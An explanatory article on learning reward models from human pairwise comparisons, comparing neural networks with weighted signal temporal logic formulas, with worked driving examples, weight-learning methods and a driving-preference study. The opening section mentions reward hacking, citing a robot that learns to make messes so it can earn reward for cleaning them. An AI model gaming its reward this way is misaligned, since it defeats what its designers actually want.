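# Temporal logic and neural networks as reward models learned from human preferences

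## What is a reward model fitted to comparisons?

A reward model is a function that takes a record of a system's behaviour and returns a number, higher for better behaviour. Its main use is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing them) to collect more reward. Sometimes the reward is obvious, as in a game with a score, but more often someone has to invent it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls the reward model a proxy for what the designer wants. Proxies written by hand go wrong in familiar ways. In a standard example, repeated in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016), a robot that earns reward each time it cleans up a mess may learn to make messes first. Earning a high score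 through behaviour that nobody wanted is usually called reward hacking.

Researchers can learn a reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. They show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a function that gives the preferred one a higher score. This function, called a reward model, is usually a neural network. It can also be a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the car's speed always stays below 30". Few experiments have compared the two directly, and most of those that test a formula don't compare it with a deep network.

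### Trajectories and comparisons

A trajectory is a record of a system's states over time, such as a car's position and speed at each step. In reinforcement learning, it usually includes the actions too. A comparison is a person's statement that one of two trajectories is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this kind of feedback up to deep networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and improved its policy against the current reward model, the program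 picked pairs of clips of the agent's recent behavior and sent them to a person, and a training step refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Much later work drops the loop. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model once on a fixed set of human comparisons, uses it to assign a reward to every step in a set of stored trajectories, and then trains a policy on them. A learned score can also guide a planner, which searches for a high-scoring trajectory instead of training a policy by trial and error. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn a score for this purpose, without reference to any particular agent, and leave it to a controller to find high-scoring trajectories.

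### From comparisons to a score

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs some account of how a difference in score becomes a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write $R(A)$ for the score of trajectory $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

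In the simplest neural reward model, a network with parameters $\theta$ looks at one step at a time and gives it a reward $r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. The score of the trajectory is the plain sum:

$$R_\theta(A) = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

Training means choosing $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

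$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

with $y = 1$ if the person chose $A$, $0$ if they chose $B$, and $\tfrac12$ for a tie. If the model gave 90% to the option that the person picked, that comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 10%, the comparison adds 2.3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on differences in reward.

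Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have mean zero before training on them. The comparisons also determine the rewards for individual steps only loosely, which matters more because the agent trains on those rewards. People judge only whole clips, and a two-step clip with rewards 3 and 1 has the same total as one with rewards 2 and 2. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and adds a penalty on rewards that are very large or change sharply from step to step.

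The Bradley–Terry model is also a rather idealised description of a person. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in score grows, whereas real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the answer is random. Yuan and colleagues worry instead that different raters want different things and a single score averages them.

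In the formula for $P(A \succ B)$, $R$ can be any function from trajectories to numbers. It does not have to come from a network or be a sum.

### Rewards that depend on the past

If a reward model scores a trajectory by adding up rewards computed from each step alone, those rewards can't depend on earlier events unless the recorded state reflects them. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a small navigation task with this problem. Entering a treasure zone earns reward only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The record on entering the treasure zone looks the same with or without the key, so no reward computed from that step alone can be right in both cases.

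Their remedy is a hidden state $h_t$, a running summary that the model updates at every step and feeds into the reward:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad R(A) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learns both the update rule $\delta$ and the reward $r$. Early and colleagues trained theirs on total scores that a program assigned to each trajectory, so their results show that such a model can recover a reward with memory, but not how well it would do so from human comparisons.

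Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human comparisons. Their network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it produces two numbers for each step: a reward $r_t$ that depends on everything up to step $t$, and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the entire trajectory, including what comes afterwards. The score is

$$R(A) = \sum_t w_t\, r_t,$$

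and the rest of the Bradley–Terry machinery stays as it was. Setting every weight to 1 and letting $r_t$ depend only on the current step gives back the memoryless model. The weights are there because people judging a clip tend to fix on a few striking moments.

The two groups that tested reward models with memory on human comparisons found that memory often helps a great deal, but not always. Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on the same comparisons and then trained policies on each. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, the policies averaged 20 points with a memoryless reward, 24 with an LSTM and 49 with the Preference Transformer, compared with 59 with the benchmark's own reward. On robot-arm tasks the three were close (73, 69 and 75). Yuan and colleagues, who still describe the memoryless network as the most common choice in the field, report a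 similar split. In one large maze it scored 6 and an existing transformer model scored 37, but on a window-closing task it scored slightly higher than every transformer. These experiments compared neural networks with one another and did not include temporal logic formulas.

### A driving rule in signal temporal logic

Temporal logic starts from the other end, with a statement about the whole trajectory. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the variant now called signal temporal logic, or STL, for specifying properties of quantities that vary continuously. Take a street with a speed limit of 30 km/h and a pedestrian crossing, and suppose the rule for a car is: never exceed 30, and at some point slow down to 5 or less. In STL this becomes

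$$\varphi = \Box\,(v \le 30) \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,(v \le 5),$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". The two inequalities are predicates, the basic tests out of which people build formulas. A predicate is true or false at each step, but it also has a margin. At 28 km/h the test $v \le 30$ holds with 2 to spare, and at 34 it fails by 4.

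Robustness extends these margins to the whole formula. It is a single number, positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and the recipe needs only minima and maxima:

| Formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| $v \le c$ | the speed is at most $c$ at this step | $c - v$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ ("and") | both parts hold | the smaller of the two values |
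| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ ("or") | at least one part holds | the larger of the two values |
| $\Box\,\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ holds at every step | the smallest value over all steps |
| $\Diamond\,\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ holds at some step | the largest value over all steps |

"And" takes the minimum because a conjunction is only as secure as its weaker part. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as "and" over time, and "eventually" as "or" over time. STL also has "not", which flips the sign, and "until". Operators can be nested and can carry a time window, so that $\Box_{[0,10]}$ covers only steps 0 to 10. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit testing in which, once a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

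### Two trajectories scored by hand

Here are two cars on that street, over five steps, with the margins of both predicates.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, speed | 28 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| A: $30 - v$ | 2 | 10 | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| A: $5 - v$ | −23 | −15 | 1 | −15 | −23 |
| Car B, speed | 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| B: $30 - v$ | 10 | 18 | 26 | 18 | −4 |
| B: $5 - v$ | −15 | −7 | 1 | −7 | −29 |

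For car A, the value of the "always" part is the smallest entry in the first row of margins, which is 2. The value of the "eventually" part is the largest entry in the second row, which is 1. "And" takes the smaller of the two values, so A has a robustness of 1. For car B, the same steps give −4 and 1, so its robustness is −4. A, which satisfies the rule, therefore scores higher than B, which breaks it.

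A and B can also be scored by summing a reward of $(30 - v)/10$ at each step, which uses the same margin as the first predicate and favours driving slowly. A's total is 0.2 + 1.0 + 2.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 5.0, and B's is 1.0 + 1.8 + 2.6 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 6.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's lead of 1.8 means that a person should prefer B about 86% of the time. B is slower for most of the street, and in a sum those steps make up for the burst of speed at the end, whereas a minimum counts only the worst step.

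Sums of step rewards can capture rules too. A step reward with a steep penalty above 30 would put A first, and a network trained on enough comparisons of this kind could learn one. The formula, for its part, can miss differences that any passenger would notice. If car A's speeds were 28, 28, 4, 28, 28, it would brake violently and then accelerate hard, but its robustness would still be 1, because the speed at step 3 alone determines the value. The sum would fall from 5.0 to 3.4.

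The two also differ in practice, because a sum provides reward at each step while robustness depends on the complete trajectory. At step 2, for example, nobody knows yet whether car A will slow down. Li and colleagues trained robots with robustness as the reward, using hand-written formulas in a close relative of STL, and could therefore give the reward only at the end of each attempt.

### Soundness

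Robustness is attractive for safety because it is sound, meaning that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is above zero and violates it if its robustness is below zero. The proof works upwards from the predicates. A margin $c - v$ is positive only when the test holds, a minimum is positive only when everything in it is positive, and a maximum is positive only when something in it is. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) also interprets the size of the robustness as roughly how far a trajectory can shift before it switches between satisfying and violating the formula. Car A's robustness of 1 means that the car would still have kept the rule if every speed reading were off by a little less than 1 km/h.

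If a reward model is sound, every trajectory that satisfies the formula outscores every trajectory that violates it, whatever comparisons the model is fitted to. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses temporal logic for this reason. Some drivers prefer a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal, and a model that faithfully learned their taste would learn that too. If the formula demands a full stop, the model scores a full stop higher even when the driver preferred the rolling one. The guarantee covers only what is in the formula, so Car A could score 1 while driving on the pavement.

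A robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether a rule was satisfied or violated, and equality constraints can produce this result. For example, "the speed is 0" means that $v \ge 0$ and $-v \ge 0$ both hold. The margins are $v$ and $-v$, and the smaller of them is never above zero, so even a perfect stop scores 0. Karagulle and colleagues had this problem with their stop-sign rule. They replaced the equality with a term that is plus infinity when the car is stopped and minus infinity when it isn't, so that the rest of the rule could rank the cars that had stopped.

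### What there is to learn in a formula

So far the formula has been entirely fixed, and comparisons have had no part in it. Learning can enter at three places.

The mildest change is to adjust the weights in weighted STL (WSTL), which attaches positive multipliers to clauses and moments. These multipliers alter the robustness value but never its sign, so they don't change which trajectories satisfy the designer's rule. The street rule over five steps has twelve weights: five for the moments under "always", five for those under "eventually", and two for the sides of "and".

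Thresholds are the numbers inside the predicates, and learning them moves the boundary between satisfying and breaking the rule. If the speed limit in the formula goes from 30 to 35, car B no longer breaks the rule. Its robustness becomes 1, the same as car A's, so robustness no longer distinguishes the two cars. Soundness still holds, but with respect to the new limit of 35.

The last part of a formula is its structure, meaning which predicates appear and how the operators join them. If the "and" in the street rule were changed to an "or", a car could drive at any speed as long as it slowed down once. Learning structure from data is an established line of research, but much of it starts from trajectories labelled as good or bad rather than from comparisons.

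A template is a formula whose structure people fix in advance and whose weights or thresholds are learned. In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues wrote the traffic rule, including its thresholds, and learned only the weights. It is fair to call such a model "learned", but the designer wrote much of it.

The choice between a formula and a neural reward model depends partly on how many comparisons each needs, whether people can read the result, how it scores out-of-distribution trajectories (those that differ systematically from the ones used in training), and how well it resists reward hacking. A formula with twelve weights has far fewer parameters than a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which has more than 130,000 and is the size Yuan and colleagues use for one of their simpler baselines, but parameter counts are weak evidence of how many comparisons a model needs. Karagulle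 and colleagues argue that learned weights are interpretable because they show which parts of a task and which moments matter. Advantages in any of these four areas matter little if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its settings can reproduce the true preference. Neural models can be misspecified, as the memoryless reward is in the task with the key, but the risk is greater for a template because its designer has ruled out so much beforehand. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four trajectories all satisfy a template with two predicates joined by "and", and the weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings of those trajectories.

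## How are a formula's weights learned from comparisons?

Car A slows gently towards the crossing (28, 20, 4, 20 and 28 km/h), while another car, C, brakes at the last moment (28, 28, 4, 28 and 28 km/h). Both have a robustness of 1 under the street rule, but most passengers would prefer A. A learning method that can adjust only the weights has to find weights that put A ahead of C and keep car B, which broke the speed limit at step 5, behind both.

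### Weighted robustness

Weighted robustness is computed like ordinary robustness, except that it multiplies each value by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum.

| Formula | Weighted robustness |
|---|---|
| $v \le c$ | $c - v$, with no weight |
| "not" $\varphi$ | $-r(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ ("and") | $\min\big(w_1 r(\varphi_1),\, w_2 r(\varphi_2)\big)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ ("or") | $\max\big(w_1 r(\varphi_1),\, w_2 r(\varphi_2)\big)$ |
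| $\Box\,\varphi$ ("always") | $\min_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\Diamond\,\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\max_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi, t)$ |

"Until" combines a maximum and a minimum in the same way and has two weights for each step. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary robustness. For the street rule the whole score is

$$r = \min\Big(p \cdot \min_t a_t(30 - v_t),\;\; q \cdot \max_t b_t(5 - v_t)\Big),$$

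where $a_1,\dots,a_5$ and $b_1,\dots,b_5$ are the weights on moments, and $p$ and $q$ are the weights on the two sides of "and".

If $a_2$ drops from 1 to 0.2 and the other eleven weights stay at 1, Car C's margin of 2 km/h below the limit at step 2 counts as 0.4. This is C's smallest value under "always", and it is below the 1 that C gets from "eventually", so C scores 0.4. Car A's margin of 10 km/h at the same step counts as 2, so A still scores 1 and beats C.

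Lowering a weight made that moment matter more because the score is a minimum. When the values are positive, a small weight shrinks its clause's value, so that clause is more likely to be the smallest and determine the score. When clauses fail and the values are negative, a large weight has that effect instead. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL with a definition that avoids this reversal. It converts the weights into shares that sum to 1, then multiplies a satisfied clause of an "and" by one minus its share and a violated clause by its share. If two clauses have weights of 4 and 2 and both have a margin of 0.25, the first counts as 0.083 and the second as 0.167, so the more important clause determines the score. If both margins are −0.25, the first counts as −0.167 and the second as −0.083, so the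 more important clause still determines the score. The later work on learning weights uses the plain products in the table.

Neither version can change a sign. Car B's margin at step 5 is −4, and −4 times any positive number is still negative, so B's total stays negative. Karagulle and colleagues show in the driving study that weighted robustness is therefore sound for any positive weights, like ordinary robustness. Weights can still rank violations. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car that can meet its deadline only by entering a blocked area or leaving its lane, where the weights determine which is the lesser violation.

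### What counts as a good fit

Suppose a person has compared several pairs, and write $s_i^+$ for the trajectory they preferred in pair $i$ and $s_i^-$ for the other. Karagulle and colleagues look for positive weights $w$ such that

$$r_w(s_i^+) > r_w(s_i^-) \quad \text{for every pair } i.$$

Often no such weights exist. People contradict themselves, and some prefer a rolling stop to a full one. Someone might also prefer C to A, which no weights can reproduce, because none of C's margins is larger than A's at the same step. The fallback is to satisfy as many comparisons as possible:

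$$\max_w \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\, r_w(s_i^+) > r_w(s_i^-) \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Unlike the cross-entropy loss of a neural reward model, this objective counts a pair ordered correctly by 0.001 as much as one ordered correctly by 10, and it penalizes a large error no more than a small one. It does not use the Bradley–Terry model. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues do use that model, with weighted robustness as the score, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They draw a finite set of candidate weights in advance and update the probability of each candidate after every answer.

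### Why a bounded box is enough

Positive weights can be arbitrarily large, which makes searching for them awkward, but Karagulle and colleagues prove that if any weights satisfy all the comparisons, then some weights between 0 and 1 do too. Their proof uses two facts. Doubling $p$ and $q$ doubles every score, so it doesn't change any comparison. Dividing all the weights of an inner operator by some number and multiplying the weight above it by the same number doesn't change the scores.

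The paper's example has an "and" inside an "eventually" over four steps. The inner weights are 1 and 2, and the outer weights are 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2. Dividing the inner weights by 2 gives 0.5 and 1, and multiplying the outer weights by 2 gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. Together, these changes leave every score the same. Dividing the outer weights by 6 then gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4, which reduces every score to a sixth but keeps the order.

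With the Bradley–Terry model, however, rescaling the scores changes the predicted probabilities. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and doubling the lead to 2 raises that chance to 88%. The 2024 variant therefore uses the overall scale to set how consistently the person chooses the higher-scoring option.

### Random sampling

The crudest solver repeatedly draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, scores every trajectory, and keeps the weights whose scores agree with the most comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for each training set in the driving study. They also wanted the two scores in a pair to differ by more than 5% of the full range of scores, partly so that a controller built on the formula would reflect the preferences more robustly.

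Guessing can work because only the order of the scores matters, so if some weights order every pair correctly, slightly different weights do too. In the comparison of A with C, a little over a quarter of the box puts A ahead, and the rest produces a tie. Five comparisons that each ruled out as much as this one, and were unrelated to each other, would leave about 2 settings in 1,000. One person's comparisons probably overlap more than that, so more settings would remain, but most formulas have many more than twelve weights. Sampling also doesn't show how far the best draw is from the best possible setting.

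### Gradient descent with softened minima and maxima

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. The number of correct comparisons is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. The minima and maxima can also prevent a comparison from showing which way to change the weights. With every weight at 1, for example, the scores of both A and C come from step 3 under "eventually", so a small change to $a_2$ affects neither score, and a small change to $q$ or $b_3$ moves both equally.

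Karagulle and colleagues soften the problem in two places. They replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep logistic curve in the difference between the two scores, and they replace minima and maxima with smooth approximations. One such approximation, which Mehdipour and colleagues give, is

$$\widetilde{\min}(x_1,\dots,x_m) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the soft minimum of 1 and 2 is 0.69, and changing the 2 now affects the result. With $\beta = 10$, the soft minimum is 1.00 to two decimals, and changing the 2 has almost no effect. An optimiser then adjusts the weights on batches of five comparisons, while a penalty keeps the weights' overall size close to its starting value. For each training set, Karagulle and colleagues ran the procedure from eleven starting points, ten random and one with every weight at 1, and reported the best result.

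Softening can break soundness. If a trajectory satisfies two clauses by 0.1 each, their soft minimum at $\beta = 1$ is −0.59, as if the trajectory had broken the rule. Returning to the exact operators after training restores soundness, since it holds for any positive weights. Karagulle and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^{10}$, which makes the approximation practically exact but also brings back most of the flatness that softening was meant to remove. On their stop-sign rule, gradient descent did about as well as random sampling and took much longer. On a more complex rule about pedestrians, gradient descent was too slow to converge, so they left it out.

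### The mixed-integer linear program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers split the problem into cases and discard a case once they prove that nothing in it beats the best solution so far. If the search finishes, the answer is a global optimum, meaning no other weights satisfy more of the comparisons.

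Minima and maxima fit this framework because each is a choice between alternatives. To make $m$ the smaller of $x$ and $y$, require $m \le x$ and $m \le y$, add a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

$$m \ge x - K(1-b), \qquad m \ge y - Kb,$$

where $K$ is a very large number. If $b$ is 1, $m$ has to equal $x$, and if $b$ is 0 it has to equal $y$. The number of correct comparisons needs one more yes-or-no variable per pair.

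The obstacle is that the score multiplies unknown weights together, so it isn't linear in them. Car A's margin at step 2, for example, enters its score as $p \cdot a_2 \cdot 10$. In the street rule one could treat $p \cdot a_2$ as a single unknown, but this fails when several products share a weight. In their 2026 paper on rankings, Karagulle and colleagues give the example of "always ($x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$)" over two steps, where the same two "and" weights apply at both steps. If the products for $x$ and $y$ are 10 and 10 at one step, the two "and" weights are equal, so the products can't be 10 and 12.5 at the other. A solver that treated all four products as separate unknowns could return those impossible values.

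Karagulle and colleagues solve this in their 2025 paper by taking logarithms:

$$\log(p \cdot a_2 \cdot 10) = \log p + \log a_2 + \log 10.$$

The last term is known, and the solver's unknowns are $\log p$ and $\log a_2$. Taking logarithms keeps positive numbers in the same order, so it doesn't change which is smallest or largest, or how any two compare. But negative numbers have no logarithm, and car A has four negative margins under "eventually".

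Structural pruning removes them. Weights never change a sign, so the sign of every part of the formula is known before learning begins. A part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula can never determine the score. Car A's robustness is positive, and so are both sides of its "and" and all five margins under "always". Under "eventually" the margins are −23, −15, 1, −15 and −23. The maximum comes from the 1 whatever the weights are, so pruning removes the other four. Six of the ten margins remain, all positive. Car B's robustness is negative, so pruning removes the whole "eventually" side, which is positive, and leaves only step 5 under "always". B's score is $-4 \cdot p \cdot a_5$. For violations like this one, the method takes logarithms of absolute values and swaps minima with maxima.

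The earlier solution lowers $a_2$ from 1 to 0.2, which on the logarithmic scale subtracts 1.61 from every entry for step 2 under "always". C's entry falls from 0.69 to −0.92 and A's from 2.30 to 0.69. The "eventually" side is $\log 1 = 0$ for both cars, so the smallest entry is 0 for A and −0.92 for C. Exponentiating these entries gives scores of 1 for A and 0.4 for C.

The method has two minor restrictions. Every "not" must stand directly in front of a predicate, but any formula can be rewritten this way. Also, a trajectory whose robustness is exactly zero stays at zero under any weights, so all such trajectories tie.

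### Flipping the answers in a robot navigation task

Karagulle and colleagues tested the whole method, from comparisons to a planned path, on a simulated robot in a 10-by-10 area. The robot starts near one corner. It must visit region A or region B, near the two neighbouring corners, within ten seconds. It must then reach region C, near the opposite corner, within the next ten seconds and stay there. Throughout, it must stay inside the area and avoid an unsafe square between the start and C.

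They drew ten random settings of the weights, used a planner to produce a trajectory for each, and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They then made three sets of preferences, consisting of an original set, a copy with one of the five preferences flipped, and a copy with all five flipped. They don't say whether a person gave the original preferences. For each set, they solved the MILP and passed the resulting formula to the planner, which searched for the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness.

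The planning step is also a MILP, but the trajectory is now the unknown and the weights are fixed numbers, so the weights don't create products of unknowns. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* describes the basic construction for formulas without weights. Each part of the formula gets a variable for its robustness, constraints for the minima and maxima link these variables, and the solver maximizes the variable for the whole formula.

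The three planned paths differed, and Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to even small changes in preference. The result shows that the chain works, and that a change in the answers can change the robot's path without any change to the rule. The claim about sensitivity is weaker, because the outermost time windows of this formula alone have 64 weights (11 + 11 + 21 + 21), and five comparisons can't determine them. Many settings of the weights will satisfy the same five answers equally well, and the solver returns one of them, so some of the difference between the paths could come from which setting it happened to return. The paper doesn't report solving the original set several times from different starting points, which would have shown how much the path varies when no answer changes. It also doesn't report how many of the five comparisons each formula satisfied,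 whether anyone preferred the resulting paths, or what a neural reward model would have done with the same data.

Weights may not be able to match every reversed preference, either. In their 2026 paper, Karagulle and colleagues tested whether the weights could rank twelve trajectories for the same task in every possible order. The test didn't confirm that they could, but it also can't prove that some order is impossible. The researchers expected this result because several of the trajectories were nearly identical.

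### Compared with training a network

If a finished MILP search shows that the best weights satisfy four comparisons out of five, the designer knows that the template can't do better and that satisfying more would require changing either the answers or the formula. When a neural network gets one comparison in five wrong, the cause could also be a poor starting point or too little training.

Weights that are optimal on the training comparisons may still predict new ones poorly, especially when dozens of weights are fitted to five answers. People who train networks often penalize large parameters to limit overfitting. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that the MILP rules out some of these penalties because its objective must be linear.

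The guarantee also no longer holds if the solver runs out of time. In a larger experiment on Formula 1 results, Karagulle and colleagues started the solver from the best of 10,000 random settings, stopped it after four hours and reported the best weights it had found. These weights improved on the starting point by up to 5%, but they may not be optimal.

The main reason to expect such limits is the size of the problem. In planning, *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) puts the number of variables at roughly the number of time steps times the number of predicates, plus the number of operators. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that MILP solvers slow down quickly as the number of binary variables grows. Both papers describe a search for one trajectory under a fixed formula. Fitting weights requires a copy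 of the calculation for every trajectory in the data, although pruning makes the copies smaller. Neural network training scales to more data far more easily, since each additional comparison adds about the same amount of work to a pass through the data. Christiano and colleagues could keep refitting their network as new answers came in.

A fitted formula has an advantage over a neural reward model because a trajectory with robustness above zero satisfies the rule, however good or bad the weights are. In a standard planning problem that Mehdipour and colleagues set out, the planner maximises robustness minus a penalty, such as one for energy use, and accepts only trajectories whose robustness is above zero. Any plan it finds therefore satisfies the rule, provided that the planner's model of the system is accurate. A score of zero has no such meaning in a neural reward model, because the Bradley–Terry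 model fixes only differences between scores.

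## How well does a formula predict people's driving preferences?

Weights fitted to a person's comparisons are useful only if they also predict comparisons the person hasn't made yet. Karagulle and colleagues tested this on people in a driving study published in 2024. They compared a weighted formula with two simple, conventional methods of learning from comparisons. Neither method is a neural network, so the study can't show how the formula would perform against a neural reward model.

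### Two scenes, fifty pairs each

In the first scene, a car approaches an intersection with a stop sign. It must eventually stop at the sign, stay stopped, and never reverse. In the second, a pedestrian is on a crosswalk as the car approaches. The car must let the pedestrian cross, either by stopping completely or by slowing down enough.

For each scene, the researchers simulated a hundred trajectories that satisfied the rule and made fifty pairs from them. They manually set a minimum distance between the two trajectories in each pair, at about the point where the difference became hard to see. Eight participants per scene then chose the trajectory they preferred in each pair.

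All of these trajectories were lawful, so soundness did not help distinguish them. The accuracy figures therefore measure only whether the weights can capture a preference for one lawful way of driving over another.

For each participant, the researchers picked 35 pairs at random for training and kept the other 15 for testing. With 15 test pairs, one answer changes the accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, so they repeated this with ten random splits and averaged the results.

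### What the formula competed against

Both baselines reduce a trajectory to six hand-made features, each a number that summarises the whole drive. One feature is the formula's robustness with every weight set to 1, so the baselines also partly rely on temporal logic.

The first baseline is a linear Bradley–Terry model. Its score is a weighted sum of the features,

$$R(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} v_k\, \psi_k(A),$$

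where $\psi_k(A)$ is the $k$-th feature of trajectory $A$ and $v_k$ is a learned coefficient, which can be negative. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a neural reward model. The only real difference is that a person has chosen the features, whereas a network would have to find its own.

The second baseline is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It takes the difference between the feature vectors of the two trajectories and predicts which one the person chose. Each comparison enters the training data twice, once in each order. The version in the study allows curved boundaries, so it can represent preferences that a weighted sum would miss.

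But a classifier that compares pairs of trajectories doesn't necessarily give each one a score. It may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and then no reward function agrees with it. Karagulle and colleagues argue that it is unclear how a controller could use models like these baselines, whereas existing planning methods can use a formula directly. This criticism is fair for the support vector machine but seems too harsh for the linear model, which gives every trajectory a number that a planner could try to maximise.

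### Accuracy on new pairs

The formula's weights in this table come from random sampling. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test accuracy | Weighted formula | Linear Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Pedestrian | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

The formula is slightly more accurate than the alternatives in both scenes. Eight participants, ten splits and 15 test pairs make 1,200 predictions per scene, but these cover only 400 different answers because each answer appears in about three test sets. With a sample size of 400, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for the formula's 77.0% accuracy in one scene and 1.4 for its 91.4% in the other.

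The three methods were tested on the same answers, so the uncertainty in the gaps between them depends on how often they disagree. If the formula and a baseline disagree on one answer in ten, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a gap of more than roughly 3 points.

The stop-sign gaps of 1.3 and 0.3 points amount to about five answers and one answer out of 400, which is negligible. The pedestrian gaps of 3.0 and 2.7 points amount to about twelve and eleven answers, which is borderline at best. Even that is generous, because it treats the 400 answers as independent. Participants judged the same fifty pairs, so one pair that happens to suit the formula can count in its favour up to eight times.

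In this study, the choice of scene mattered far more than the choice of model. The difference between the two scenes was 14 points for the formula and 12 to 13 for the baselines. Even if all eight participants had given identical answers, leaving only fifty independent answers per scene, the formula's 14-point difference would be about twice its standard error.

The baselines' features also affect the comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, with four participants per scene, Karagulle and colleagues gave the baselines a Fourier transform of each trajectory, which describes it as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. With those inputs, the linear model fitted the training pairs better than the other methods but did significantly worse on new ones. In the published version, the linear model is within about a point of the formula at the stop sign. Both the features and the participants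 changed between versions, so the features may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a designer can make a formula look good by choosing poor features for the baseline, or bad by choosing poor predicates.

Karagulle and colleagues describe their method as competitive with the baselines at capturing preferences, which is about right. Their formula can never rank a violation above a lawful trajectory, but for these participants it predicted preferences as well as the two baseline models, which lack that restriction.

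### How consistent were the participants?

The researchers asked participants the stop-sign questions twice and measured how often each person gave the same answer, because no model can predict answers that the person would not repeat. Every method did worse on new pairs for less consistent participants.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each answer reflects the person's real taste with probability $q$, independently of the others. The two answers to a repeated question then agree with probability

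$$c = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Someone who repeats 80% of their answers has a $q$ of about 0.89, so even a perfect model of their taste would miss about 11% of their answers. At 65% agreement, $q$ is about 0.77, and no model could be expected to exceed about 77% accuracy. This calculation is crude because people slip more often on close pairs than on easy ones. Still, the 77% accuracy at the stop sign could reflect a poor model, inconsistent participants, or both.

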